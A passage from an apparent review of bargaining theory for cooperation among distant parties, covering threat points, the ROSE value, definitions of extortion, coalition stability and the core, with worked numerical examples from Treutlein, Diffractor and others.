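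With equal weights in Treutlein's example, the largest total is 8, at (4, 4). The threats give a difference of −3 − 2 = −5. Player 1's share is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 and player 2's is 6.5, which is impossible because player 2 can never get more than 5. With r = 2, the largest total is 12, and the threats give −3 − 4 = −7. The shares are 2.5 and 9.5, and dividing player 2's share by its weight gives 4.75. The players can reach (2.5, 4.75) without any transfers, so r = 2 works, and no other ratio does.

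For more than two parties, each possible coalition S plays a threat game against everyone outside it. Let δ(S) be the largest lead in total weighted payoff that S can secure over the others. For the coalition of everyone, δ is the largest total weighted payoff. A party's share is found by averaging δ(S) over the coalitions of each size that include it, then averaging those results over all sizes. Kohlberg and Neyman show that, when payments are possible, this is the only rule that meets five conditions, including one that gives everyone 0 if no coalition has any threat power.

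Their three-player example shows how much these threats can matter. Players 1 and 2 each choose one of two options, and player 3 has no choice. All three players get 2 if players 1 and 2 both choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. Everyone prefers the first outcome, and players 1 and 2 could reach it without a deal. Yet player 3 gets less than 2, because the other two can threaten a choice that would hurt all three. Alone, player 3 trails the other two by 2, so δ is −2. Together with one other player, it can secure a lead of 2/3, and the coalition of all three has 6. Player 3's share is (−2 + 2/3 + 6)/3, or about 1.56, and the other two get about 2.22 each.

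When payments are impossible, the same weights must work for every coalition's threats. Harsanyi proved that such weights exist under fairly mild conditions, but with more than two parties there may be several sets of them, which is a practical problem for parties who have to find the weights separately. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, propose treating what coalitions can do as limits on the agreement instead of subtracting it from anyone's payoff.

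### Commitment

If talks broke down, player 2 would get 3 by being selfish and 2 by carrying out the threat, so player 1 might reasonably expect player 2 to back down. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprint of a 1959 lecture, calls this the threatener's basic problem. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, which makes the threat implausible, so the threatener has to find a way to make it believable.

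Nash's theory assumes that players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi et al., 1994) explains. If players cannot bind themselves in this way, player 1 can ignore the threat, and the baseline returns to (3, 3). The theory may therefore suit only parties who can bind themselves, and Treutlein doubts that it suits humans.

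Repeated dealings may make threats easier to enforce. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) study two players who interact indefinitely and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's original setting. But parties without contact can't sign contracts or build a reputation with each other, so player 1 would have to infer player 2's commitment only by reasoning about what such a player would do.

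A threat is also risky if the other party may refuse. Suppose player 1 would certainly accept (4, 4) but would reject the threat-based agreement with probability p, in which case player 2 carries out the threat. Player 2's expected payoff is then 4.75 − 2.75p, which is more than 4 only if p is below about 27%.

### Coercion

Even if player 2 can commit to a threat, player 1 may have good reason not to give in. Treutlein thinks it reasonable that rational agents should refuse coercion, and that a party should therefore not measure its gains from trade against an opponent's threat. The fourth view builds on this idea by using baselines that resist threats.

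Counting threats also rewards parties who contribute nothing. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, a public official must approve or reject a large number of projects, each worth 1 to its owner. The official gains nothing from the projects, but the value gives the official about a quarter of their total worth. An official who could decide on each project separately would get half. Kohlberg and Neyman use these figures to measure how much an official could collect in bribes. The figures are useful for predicting how much a powerful party can extract, but it is much less clear that strangers looking for a mutually acceptable compromise should adopt them.

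Treutlein suspects that threats matter even less in cooperation without contact than in ordinary bargaining, since nobody makes explicit threats. But nobody makes explicit offers either, and Treutlein still uses bargaining theory to predict what the parties will settle on. If they can infer each other's offers, they may also be able to infer each other's threats.

Treutlein also proves that the threat-based outcome is a dependency equilibrium, even when it is worse for some party than no cooperation. The supporting belief is like the one for the no-cooperation point, except that the unlikely alternative is threats instead of selfish behavior. In the example, player 1 then expects 2.5 from following the agreement and at most −3 from departing, while player 2 expects 4.75 and at most 3. In general, if a party could do better than the agreement by acting differently against the others' threats,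 that action would have been a better fallback, and the original point would not have been the threat point. As before, the result gives no reason to think that distant parties hold such a belief.

### When parties can only help

Threats make no difference in the example so far, because neither Alice nor Bob can harm the other. If Alice planned to give Bob something when they disagreed, she would raise his disagreement payoff and lower her own, and both changes would weaken her position. Wasting resources would lower her own payoff and leave his unchanged. Her best fallback is therefore to spend everything on herself, and Bob's is to spend everything on himself, so the threat point is the no-cooperation point, (10, 3.16). If Alice's region also contained something useless to her but valuable to Bob, she would leave it idle at the threat point.

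Now suppose Alice can spend one unit on something in her region that Bob hates, which lowers his utility by 1. No Pareto-optimal compromise uses this option, so the possible compromises stay the same. But the threat point is now (9, 2.16), and the range of admissible weight ratios widens from 1.58–2.24 to 1.08–2.45. The Nash solution moves from (11.31, 3.84) to (11.69, 3.64), which still gives Bob more than the 3.16 he gets when both look after themselves. If the unit lowered his utility by 3, the Nash solution would be (12.92, 2.88), and he would get less than 3.16.

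## Fourth view: threats must not count

If threats count, Alice gets more when her threat is worse. With a unit that could lower Bob's utility by 3, the Nash solution gave her 12.92. If the unit could lower Bob's utility by 20, she would get 14.89 and Bob 0.67. On the fourth view, harm that a party would inflict only to extract concessions should not move the disagreement point.

### Why yielding invites threats

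The main argument, made by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, is that counting threats gives everyone a reason to invent worse ways of hurting people, even if nobody ever uses them. Suppose that parties who can pay each other divide their gains by the CoCo value, the threat-based rule. If one party acquires an option that it doesn't care about and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first party can demand $500 for not using it.

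Diffractor blames the condition that gaining options never makes a party worse off, which is close to Nash's first axiom about fallbacks. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If the car gets a steering wheel, the driver does worse, because the opponent will demand that they swerve some of the time. Similarly, you might pay a lot to someone whom chance had locked into harming you, but that is no reason to pay someone who could choose not to harm you.

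*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that among people who deal with each other repeatedly, the response to one threat can be a signal to others who might make threats later. Parties without contact send no such signals, but if Alice plans her fallback by predicting Bob, a harmful fallback is worth planning only if she predicts that he would yield to it.

A reader of Diffractor's post answered that if Bob can adopt a policy of ignoring threats, Alice can adopt a policy of carrying them out whenever bargaining fails, and hers is the better policy if he responds to it. Diffractor later described two Chicken players who crash because each refuses to give in to threats and counts the other's insistence on going straight as a threat.

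### Telling a threat from an offer

The fourth view therefore needs a way to recognize threats. Armstrong (2016), in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, defines extortion by comparing outcomes with a default, which is what happens if nobody threatens anybody. A demand is extortion if four things hold:

- The extorter likes the victim's surrender best.
- The victim would rather have the default than surrender.
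- The extorter would rather have the default than carry out the threat.
- The victim would rather have the default than suffer the threat.

Ordinary negotiators also make threats, since every offer implies that they may walk away. But walking away only restores the default, so these threats don't meet the last condition.

Whether Alice's threat is extortion depends on the default. If the default is the no-cooperation point, where Bob gets 3.16, then threatening to lower his utility by 3 is extortion because he ends up with 2.88, but threatening to lower it by 1 is not, because he ends up with 3.64. If the default is instead the agreement they would have reached without threats, which would have given Bob 3.84, the smaller threat is extortion too.

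Armstrong's examples show how hard it is to agree on a default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was no missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets thought countries could station missiles with their allies, as the Americans did in Turkey. When managers want to cut pay, the union's default is the company's long-standing pay policy, and the managers' default is a profitable company. If two people must trade food for water to survive, it is unclear whether "both die" can be a default, since neither would let it happen. A photographer who sells an adulterous couple pictures of themselves seems to be blackmailing them, but this is less clear if the couple merely wandered into a shot of someone else. Armstrong concludes that having some known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust to a default they know.

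One reader proposed a test that relies less on norms. A demand is extortion if you would be better off being known never to respond to such demands, and trade if you would be better off being known as willing to respond. This test matches the incentive argument, but it requires judging what the other party would have done if it had believed something different about you.

A threat-free default is easier to find for Alice and Bob than for the Americans and the Soviets. Treutlein considers the no-cooperation point a plausible one when utilities are additively separable, although it causes problems for groups. Diffractor also suggests counting a fallback only if each party would want to follow it when talks fail. In general, many pairs of fallbacks meet this condition, but with separable utilities only the no-cooperation point does, apart from ties.

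### The maximin payoff

Another possible baseline is the maximin payoff, the most that a party can guarantee itself. This is the security level from the third view, and it requires no judgment about motives. If Alice and Bob cannot harm each other, their maximin payoffs are 10 and 3.16, the same as at the no-cooperation point. If Alice can spend a unit to lower Bob's utility by 1, his maximin payoff falls to 2.16, while hers stays at 10.

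Using these payoffs as the disagreement point leaves Bob worse off. The Nash solution becomes (12.11, 3.40), which gives Alice more than the 11.69 she got from the threat point. Carrying out the threat would lower Alice's payoff by one unit. The maximin baseline includes the harm to Bob but leaves out her loss. The baseline payoffs of 10 and 2.16 cannot occur together.

The maximin payoff is more useful as a minimum. Diffractor requires a threat-resistant rule to give everyone at least that much.

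### A rule for parties who can pay

In 2022 Diffractor proposed such a rule, the ROSE value, which Treutlein lists among the work on disagreement points that deserves review. The rule is easiest to explain when the parties can pay each other and only one of them has any other decision to make.

Suppose the owner of a plot can build a garage, worth $41 to him and nothing to his neighbor, or plant a garden, worth $20 to him and $50 to her. He could also build a pigsty, worth nothing to him, that would cost her $100. The garden has the largest total value, $70. The CoCo value gives him $85 and leaves her with a loss of $15, because he could build the pigsty. Under the ROSE value, she pays him just enough to make the garden as good for him as the garage. He ends up with $41 and she ends up with $29, whether or not the pigsty is an option.

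Diffractor proves that no other division meets five conditions in cases of this kind:

1. Everyone gets at least their maximin payoff.
2. The parties choose the largest total.
3. Extra actions that only reproduce payoffs already available change nothing.
4. The owner never loses by gaining actions.
5. If he can destroy value at no cost to himself, this changes nothing.

To see why, first suppose that the owner can choose only the garden or a special action, X, which gives him $41 and her $29. He can guarantee himself $41 by choosing X, and she can guarantee herself $29 by paying nothing. Since no total exceeds $70, those must be their payoffs. Next, we let him destroy value freely, which changes nothing by the fifth condition. He can then get the same payoffs as the garage and the pigsty give by choosing X and destroying some of the value, so adding those two options changes nothing either.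 Finally, we remove X and the power to destroy value. By the fourth condition he gets at most $41, and the garage guarantees him $41, so he gets exactly $41 and she gets the remaining $29.

### Initiative games

When both parties have decisions to make, Diffractor uses what the post calls initiative games. The party with the initiative commits to a plan and assumes that the other will respond only by pursuing its own payoff. It pays the other just enough to choose the response with the largest total payoff. Its surplus is that total minus what the other could have gotten by responding selfishly. The party without the initiative then suggests moving to the outcome with the largest total payoff overall, where it gives the first party the surplus that party could have extracted and keeps the rest.

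Let s be the largest total, and let e₁ and e₂ be the most that each party can extract when it has the initiative. The ROSE value is the average over the two orders, so party 1 gets

½s + ½(e₁ − e₂),

and party 2 gets ½s − ½(e₁ − e₂). This is the third view's formula with extractable surplus in place of disagreement payoffs. For the neighbors, s is 70, the owner can extract 41 and the neighbor 29, which gives the same division as before.

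Diffractor deliberately assumes that the other party responds selfishly. If parties could also commit to policies for responding to each other's policies, Diffractor expects they would end up with the threat "I'll hurt you as badly as I can unless you let me win."

### The destruction game

Diffractor tests for threat resistance by giving every party buttons that destroy some of the other parties' utility. A party loses nothing by pressing its buttons and can press them alongside any other action. Some parties may have more powerful buttons than others. Diffractor proves that adding the buttons doesn't change the ROSE value. If the owner has a button that costs his neighbor $100, pressing it lowers both the total and what she could get for herself by $100, so the difference, which is what he can extract, stays the same.

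The buttons in this test are unconditional, and Diffractor concedes that some conditional threats still work. Suppose the neighbor can block the driveway at no cost, which would make a garage worthless but not affect a garden. When she has the initiative, she only has to leave the owner the $20 the garden is worth to him, so she can extract $50. When he has the initiative, he still extracts $41 and she gets $29. On average she gets $39.50, up from $29. She would earn no more if blocking the driveway also cost him thousands of dollars, so she has no reason to invent anything worse. In a comment, Diffractor reports finding a different rule that provably avoids the problem, but says it still needs a lot of work.

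It isn't clear that a good rule should ignore every conditional threat. One commenter pointed out that defending your house against a burglar is a conditional threat too, since it harms the burglar only if he tries to steal your gold. Whether blocking the driveway resembles extortion or self-defense depends on whether the owner was entitled to a usable garage, which is again Armstrong's problem.

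### Weights for parties who cannot pay

Without payments, Diffractor finds compromise weights by Harsanyi's method of guessing and checking, with the ROSE value in place of the CoCo value.

For Alice and Bob, the calculation is simple because their utilities are separable. What Alice does in her region affects Bob by the same amount whatever he does, so that effect cancels out of the surplus she can extract. Each party therefore gets what it could produce for itself at home, plus the entire surplus that the compromise creates in the other's region. At weight ratio r, the surplus in Bob's region is 5 + r²/2 − √10·r, so Alice should get 10 plus that amount. The compromise gives her 15 − r². The two are equal when r = 2√10/3 ≈ 2.11, which gives the outcome (10.56, 4.22).

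| Rule | Alice cannot harm Bob | Harm of 1 | Harm of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, from the no-cooperation point | (11.31, 3.84) | (11.31, 3.84) | (11.31, 3.84) |
| Nash, from the threat point | (11.31, 3.84) | (11.69, 3.64) | (12.92, 2.88) |
| Nash, from maximin payoffs | (11.31, 3.84) | (12.11, 3.40) | (13.26, 2.64) |
| ROSE | (10.56, 4.22) | (10.56, 4.22) | (10.56, 4.22) |

Conditional threats are also impossible here, because separability means that the harm Alice does cannot depend on what Bob does. They become possible if the parties can predict each other and make their actions depend on the predictions, as in acausal trade proper.

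The ROSE value gives Alice less than the Nash solution from the no-cooperation point does. She owns twice as much as Bob, but she gains 0.56 and he gains 1.05, because the surplus from each party's help goes entirely to the party it helps, and the helper only recovers its costs.

In other games, several sets of weights may work. In Treutlein's example with the threatening player 2, equal weights give (4, 4), which the players reach by helping each other. Setting r = 2 also works. The largest weighted total is then 12, and the players' weighted shares are the amounts they can extract, 3 for player 1 and 9 for player 2. Dividing by the weights gives (3, 4.5), which the players reach by mixing (4, 4) and (2, 5) equally. By symmetry, r = ½ gives (4.5, 3). None of the three solutions changes if player 2 loses the ability to harm player 1, and all three give player 1 at least the 3 it gets when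 both are selfish. However, players who cannot confer might aim for different solutions.

Diffractor suggests bargaining over the solutions by the same method and repeating this until the remaining disagreement is tiny. The idea is unproven, and parties without contact would have to carry out every round separately in their heads.

It is also unproven that suitable weights always exist. Diffractor has an existence theorem for a family of similar rules, but it requires that a party with zero weight still receive something if it can help others. The ROSE value fails this condition because it gives nobody more than the best payoff available to them without payments, which is zero for such a party once utilities are multiplied by their weights.

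### More than two parties

Diffractor first extended the rule by letting any two opposing groups play as if they were two large players, then averaging what each party adds to the groups it could join. This can leave a party with less than its maximin payoff. For example, suppose a shared house contains a bomb that will explode unless someone puts a dollar in it. The bomb is a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, while the housemates lose everything in an explosion. Nearly every group that includes the bomb does best by preventing the explosion and accepting the bomb's loss of 1, so adding the bomb to a group usually lowers the group's value by 1. With ten housemates, the bomb's value is about −0.82, although it can guarantee itself 0. At that value, nobody puts in the whole dollar, and the bomb explodes.

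The final version drops the groups and ranks all the parties in a random order of initiative. Each party gets the surplus it adds by joining those above it in the order, after they have paid the parties below enough to cooperate. The average over all orders is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction." Diffractor proves that when parties can pay each other, this value gives every party at least its maximin payoff, so the bomb gets its dollar. The result of the destruction game also holds for any number of parties.

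### When nothing happens without agreement

So far, each party could act on its own. In a standard bargaining problem, by contrast, the parties either agree on an outcome or get their disagreement payoffs. Under the ROSE rule, both parties give up the same weighted amount compared with the best they could ask for, while the Nash solution equalizes their weighted gains over the disagreement point.

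The disagreement point therefore matters only by limiting what each party can ask for. Suppose Alice and Bob would both get 0 without an agreement. Alice could then ask for as much as 15 and Bob for as much as 7.63, and the rule gives r ≈ 2.54 and the outcome (8.52, 5.09). Lowering Bob's disagreement payoff to −5 or even −500 changes nothing, since every outcome gives him at least 0 anyway. The Nash solution would move from (10, 4.47) to (12.59, 3.11) if his payoff fell to −5. In Diffractor's version, if two parties have settled on a fair deal and then learn that failing to agree means being eaten by sharks, they should keep the deal, unless the old disagreement point was limiting what one of them could demand.

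The no-cooperation point does impose such limits on Alice and Bob. Alice can ask for at most 12.5 and Bob for at most 4.47, which gives r ≈ 1.92 and the outcome (11.30, 3.85). The same method gave (10.56, 4.22) when each party controlled its own region, so the answer still depends on how one describes the situation.

Under the ROSE value, the price of a sale can depend heavily on how we describe the sale. In one commenter's objection, a baker has already baked a loaf and does not care whether he gives it to a customer or throws it away. The customer then pays him one cent, however much she wants the bread. If he demanded more and threatened to throw the loaf away, the rule would treat this as a threat. But if we describe the sale as a bargaining problem, the same rule splits the difference. In Diffractor's example, an item worth $5 to one person and $13 to the other sells for $9.

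The commenter suggested settling the price before the baking, when the baker can still refuse and save the cost of the ingredients. If these cost $1, a customer who is sure to want the bread pays $1.01. If there is a 50% chance that she will want it, she pays $2.02 when she does. This is similar to Oesterheld's advice to commit early, and it keeps the baker in business. But if the customer is sure to want the bread and it is worth $5 to her, she still gains $3.99, while the baker gains one cent.

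## Fifth view: groups must not do better alone

On the fifth view, a good compromise must not leave any group of parties better off dropping the others and compromising among themselves. The participation constraints so far don't guarantee this, because they only compare what each party gets from the compromise with what it gets if it refuses.

All three cake lovers gain from the division that Oesterheld suggested, which gives them 5, 4 and 2. But persons 1 and 2 can do better without person 3. They own one strawberry and four vanilla cakes between them. If person 1 takes three vanilla cakes and person 2 takes the other vanilla cake and the strawberry cake, person 1 gets 6 and person 2 gets 5.

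Parties without contact cannot sign an agreement, and each decides whose utilities to include in its objective. Treutlein therefore thinks that some of them could choose to cooperate as a smaller group, and that if a compromise among all of them were unstable, finding the right group would be a hard problem.

### The core

A group can improve on an outcome if its members, cooperating only among themselves, can each get strictly more. The core is the set of feasible outcomes that no group can improve on. Let V(S) be the set of payoff vectors that a group S can secure for its members. A feasible outcome x is in the core if, for every group S and every y in V(S), at least one member i of S has xᵢ ≥ yᵢ.

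A single party counts as a group, so every outcome in the core satisfies the participation constraints. All the parties together also count as a group, so no other outcome is better for everyone.

In the cake example, the Nash solution, with payoffs of about 4.83, 6.67 and 1.92, is in the core. If persons 1 and 2 left and gave person 1 more than 4.83, person 2 would get less than 5.58, which is below the 6.67 person 2 gets in the Nash solution.

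The core can also be empty. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, give an example with three parties who can pay each other. One party alone produces nothing, any two produce 0.8, and all three produce 1. To keep a pair from leaving, its members must get at least 0.8 between them. Adding this up over the three pairs counts each party twice, so the three would need at least 1.2 in total, but they have only 1. According to *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025), Aivazian and Callen called the result "endless recontracting", because someone can always offer a better deal to part of the group.

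### What the outsiders do

When persons 1 and 2 leave with their cake, their payoff doesn't depend on what person 3 does next. In other cases, a group's payoff depends on what the people it leaves behind do. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, list the usual assumptions: the outsiders try to hurt the group as much as they can, act separately, or unite as a single bloc. Each assumption gives a different V(S), and often a different core.

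Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let a group assign probabilities to the ways outsiders might organize themselves. They study symmetric games, in which a group's payoff depends only on the sizes of the groups. In these games, they show that when a group benefits from outsiders uniting, the core is not empty as long as groups consider such unions increasingly unlikely as the number of players grows. They justify this assumption by arguing that larger numbers of outsiders find it harder to coordinate.

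### A third party that the others would leave out

Treutlein's Example 64 has three players. Each player's action adds some amount to every player's payoff, and players 1 and 2 have these options:

| | Selfish | For the pair | For all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | (3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| **Player 2** | (0, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |

Player 3 can either produce (0, 0, 3) by being selfish or (0.5, 0.5, 0) by helping the others. Without cooperation, everyone is selfish and gets 3.

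Players 1 and 2 are in the same position, so each has a weight of 1, and player 3 has a weight of c. For players 1 and 2, the selfish option adds 3 to the weighted sum, the pair option adds 5, and the option for all three adds 4 + 2c. For player 3, the selfish option adds 3c and helping adds 1.

| c | Players 1 and 2 act | Player 3 is | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | for the pair | helpful | (5.5, 5.5, 0) |
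| 1/3 to 1/2 | for the pair | selfish | (5, 5, 3) |
| Above 1/2 | for all three | selfish | (4, 4, 7) |

If we test each player separately, every c of at least 1/3 is admissible. But players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by acting for the pair, and player 3 cannot harm them. When c is above 1/2, the compromise gives them only 4 each, so they do better by leaving. Only values of c from 1/3 to 1/2 pass both the individual test and the pair test.

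Players 1 and 2 would leave the compromise under the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or equal gains. The Nash solution uses c = 1/2, where the option for the pair and the option for all three tie, and players 1 and 2 choose the option for all three two-thirds of the time. The payoffs are (4.33, 4.33, 5.67). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with Treutlein's definition of the ideal payoffs, gives (4.5, 4.5, 5), and equal gains would give everyone 4.6.

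Treutlein points out that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the largest gain to the player who contributes little. Every outcome in the core, by contrast, gives player 3 exactly 3, the same as without cooperation, although all three players would do better at (4, 4, 7). When player 1 or 2 switches from acting for the pair to acting for all three, players 1 and 2 lose half a point each and player 3 gains 2. Player 3 could make up their loss only by switching completely to helping, and would then lose 3 points itself.

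### When no outcome passes both tests

In Example 64, the two tests at least have some outcomes in common. In Treutlein's Example 66, they have none. Player 3 always produces (0, 0, 5), since its other options only waste its resources. Players 1 and 2 have these options:

| | Selfish | For the pair | For all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | (5, 0, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| **Player 2** | (0, 5, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |

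When players 1 and 2 pursue their own aims, they happen to benefit player 3, so the payoffs without cooperation are (5, 5, 15). Treutlein suggests imagining that players 1 and 2 also share an aim that does not benefit player 3.

With weights of 1, 1 and c, the selfish option adds 5 + 5c to the weighted sum, the option for the pair adds 8, and the option for all three adds 6 + 6c. If c is above 1/3, the outcome is (6, 6, 17), which everyone prefers to no cooperation. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by acting for the pair, leaving player 3 with 5. If c is below 1/3, the compromise itself produces (8, 8, 5), and player 3 gets 10 less than without cooperation.

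No outcome in between works either. Treutlein's proof requires that players 1 and 2 each get at least 8, which is slightly too strict, because a pair leaves only if both members gain. We therefore also have to check outcomes where only one of them gets at least 8. Player 3 gets at most 10 in any outcome that players 1 and 2 cannot both improve on. This maximum occurs at (9, 4, 10) and its mirror image, and it is still well below 15.

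Treutlein calls this a strong argument against using the no-cooperation point as the disagreement point. A baseline of 15 for player 3 assumes that players 1 and 2 will go back to being selfish if the three-way compromise fails. But if they can cooperate with player 3, they can presumably cooperate with each other, and both would gain by doing so. Players 1 and 2 therefore have no reason to guarantee player 3 at least 15.

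The result depends on what player 3 expects to happen if it refuses. If it thinks players 1 and 2 will then cooperate with each other with probability p, it expects 15 − 10p from refusing. If players 1 and 2 must also get at least the 5 each can get by being selfish, the most player 3 can get in an outcome the pair accepts is 8.75, at (8.75, 5, 8.75) or its mirror image. The core is therefore empty unless p is at least 62.5%. The symmetrical outcome (8, 8, 5) is in the core only if player 3 is certain that the other two would cooperate.

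### Outsiders at their worst, without threats

Treutlein then asks whether a core exists if groups expect less from outsiders. If outsiders respond with whatever hurts a departing group most, the core is as large as it can be, but threats can again influence the compromise. Treutlein prefers to assume that outsiders may form any groups they like and that each group acts in a Pareto-optimal way for its own members, which rules out pointless harm. The departing group expects the worst outcome within those limits.

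Let A_ij be the smallest amount that player i contributes to player j under any Pareto-optimal plan of any group that includes i, counting i alone as a group. In Example 66, player 1 contributes nothing to player 3 when acting for the pair, so A₁₃ = 0, and nothing to player 2 when acting only for itself, so A₁₂ = 0.

Treutlein proves that if utilities are additively separable and a departing group expects A_ij from each outsider, the core is never empty. The proof uses Herbert Scarf's 1967 theorem that the core of a balanced game is not empty. In a balanced game, the parties can do no better by dividing their time among overlapping groups than by all cooperating.

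With three players, for example, each could spend half its time in each of its two pairs. Suppose every pair could secure for its members their payoffs in some list x. The game is balanced only if all three players together can also reach x, and the same must hold for every other way of dividing their time among groups.

Suppose each player acts half the time as it would in one of its pairs and half the time as it would in the other. Separability means that the contributions add up, so player 3 gets half of what players 1 and 2 would each give it as partners. The rest of the time, players 1 and 2 act for each other. This may be bad for player 3, but they still give it at least A₁₃ and A₂₃ respectively, because those are the least they give it under any group's plan. Player 3 assumed exactly these amounts from the player left out when it calculated what it could get in a pair, so it ends up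 with at least x₃. The same reasoning applies to the other players.

The proof fails if groups expect outsiders to be selfish. In Example 66, player 3 would then expect to get 5 from each of players 1 and 2, but they give it nothing while they act for each other.

Treutlein leaves open what happens if some parties' utilities are not separable. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) extends Scarf's result to other settings, including games in which groups can wage war on each other or veto each other's plans.

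### The baseline that this suggests

Treutlein uses the same worst-case amounts to propose a new disagreement point. Each party's disagreement payoff is the most it can produce for itself plus the worst-case contributions of all the others:

dⱼ = (the most that j can produce for itself) + Σᵢ A_ij, summed over the other parties.

In Example 66, each player can produce 5 for itself and expects nothing from the others, so the disagreement point is (5, 5, 5). Player 3's participation constraint falls from 15 to 5, and (8, 8, 5) becomes acceptable.

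No combination of fallback behaviors leads to (5, 5, 5). If players 1 and 2 are selfish, player 3 gets 15, and if they act for their joint benefit, they get 8 each. Each 5 is one player's worst case, and the three worst cases cannot all happen together.

This disagreement point does not always lead to a stable bargaining solution, though Treutlein presents it as one that does. In Example 66, the Nash solution from (5, 5, 5) is (7, 7, 11), and players 1 and 2 can still get 8 each by leaving. In Example 64, the new disagreement point is (3, 3, 3), the same as the old one, so the Nash solution is as unstable as before. The new disagreement point guarantees only that its participation constraints are compatible with stability, since every outcome in Treutlein's core satisfies them.

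Treutlein also notes that if the disagreement point is in the core, the Nash solution will be too. This doesn't help much, because no outcome is better for everyone than a point in the core. A baseline of (8, 8, 5), for example, would be stable only because it is already the bargaining outcome.

The parties could instead keep the disagreement point and treat stability as a separate requirement. Vohra and Ray do this by applying the Nash solution only to outcomes that no group would leave. They assume a departing group would divide its payoffs by the same rule. Under this assumption, three parties who can pay each other can always agree on an efficient outcome if together they produce at least as much as they would in separate groups. In the example where each pair produces 0.8, the three parties settle on 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, although the core is empty.

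The rule doesn't settle on one outcome in Example 64. If players 1 and 2 left together, they would get 5 each, so a compromise is safe as long as one of them gets at least 5. The product of the gains is then largest at both (5, 4, 3.67) and (4, 5, 3.67). Player 3 finally gains something, but either player 1 or player 2 gets only 4. People in a room could toss a coin to choose, but players without contact can't tell from the rule which outcome to aim for.

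### The party that loses

In Example 66, player 3 can object to a baseline of 5 because cooperation between players 1 and 2 lowers its payoff from 15 to 5. But if player 3 measures its gains from its payoff when nobody cooperates, it will reject any compromise that players 1 and 2 would accept.

In Example 66, this rejection changes nothing, because player 3 has nothing to offer and does the same thing either way. Rejection matters more if player 3 can help. Suppose it could give up two points to give players 1 and 2 one point each. If it always did this, and players 1 and 2 acted for all three 40% of the time and for just the two of them otherwise, the payoffs would be (8.2, 8.2, 7.8), which is better for all three than (8, 8, 5). A player 3 that insisted on 15 would refuse, and would get 5 if the other two went on cooperating without it.

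Under Armstrong's definition of extortion, player 3 does not give in to a threat by accepting the baseline of 5, though player 3 might argue otherwise. An extorter would rather have the default than carry out the threat, but players 1 and 2 prefer cooperating with each other to no cooperation, whatever player 3 does. They harm player 3 as a side effect of pursuing their shared aim.

This makes the lower baseline a more reasonable prediction of what player 3 can get. Whether it is also fair depends on whether player 3 had any claim to the benefits it received when the other two acted selfishly.

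### Whom to include

In the CLR post, Lukas Gloor informally discusses which value systems to include in a compromise. Including more could give more agents across the universe a reason to help yours, but Gloor argues that each new participant also takes a share of everyone's attention, and that working out how best to help three value systems takes much less time than doing it for three hundred. The gains come from shared aims and from differences in what each party does well, so it matters more to include the value systems that offer large gains than to include many.

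Gloor therefore suggests cooperating mainly with value systems we already know, because we are in a good position to help them. Civilizations with entirely alien values would presumably do the same with the values they know. Clusters might also form around shared priorities. For example, four value systems might promote one cause and four might promote another, with some belonging to both clusters.

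DiGiovanni's argument that agents' choices correlate mostly with those of agents who share their values also gives some support to this conclusion. If player 1's decision is good evidence about player 2's but poor evidence about player 3's, players 1 and 2 may be the only group that can form.

Gloor's reason for leaving parties out is that thinking about them takes computing power. Gloor says agents with unlimited computing power would gain the most from a compromise that included everyone. This fails for players 1 and 2 in Example 64, even though thinking uses none of their resources. They get 5 each without player 3 and 4.6 each if all three gain equally.

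Oesterheld argues against excluding others too readily, because using a trick to exclude them is evidence that others are excluding us. This argument is strongest when the parties are in similar positions. In the example where pairs produce 0.8 and all three parties produce 1, any two parties can raise their shares from 1/3 to 0.4 by leaving out the third party. But if all three reason this way and each is equally likely to be left out, each expects only 2/3 of 0.4, or about 0.27, which is less than 1/3.

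The reason is weaker in Example 64. Players 1 and 2 can see that they are not in player 3's position, so deciding to leave player 3 out gives them little evidence that anyone would leave them out.

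## What happens if one party declines

In Example 66, player 3's reason to join the compromise depended on what it thought players 1 and 2 would do if it refused. Alice and Bob face the same question. When talks between a union and a company collapse, both sides see it happen and change their behavior. But if Alice declines the compromise, Bob never finds out and cannot respond, so it isn't obvious what she stands to lose.

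### Three meanings of refusal

Oesterheld faces this problem when trying to state the equal-gains condition, because a party's gain depends on what it would get by staying out. Oesterheld considers three ways to specify that outcome.

If one party declines, everyone might stop cooperating, which makes the no-cooperation point the right comparison. The others might instead carry on but drop the refuser's utility from the weighted sum. The party can also use its own decision theory to compare what it should expect if it cooperates with what it should expect if it declines, in whatever sense of "if" that theory uses. Oesterheld warns that these expectations are hard to calculate.

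With only two parties, dropping the refuser gives the same result as ending all cooperation. A sum without Alice's utility contains only Bob's, so Bob spends all 5 of his units on himself. With more parties, the results can differ if the others' cooperation has side effects on the refuser, as it did on player 3 in Example 66. *Asymmetric ECL* (Finnveden, 2023) gives a similar case, in which players i and j each gain $2 by cooperating with each other, which costs player k $2. If k expects its refusal to end all cooperation, it should refuse any deal that costs it money. If it expects i and j to go ahead regardless, which Finnveden thinks more likely, it should accept any deal that costs it less than $2.

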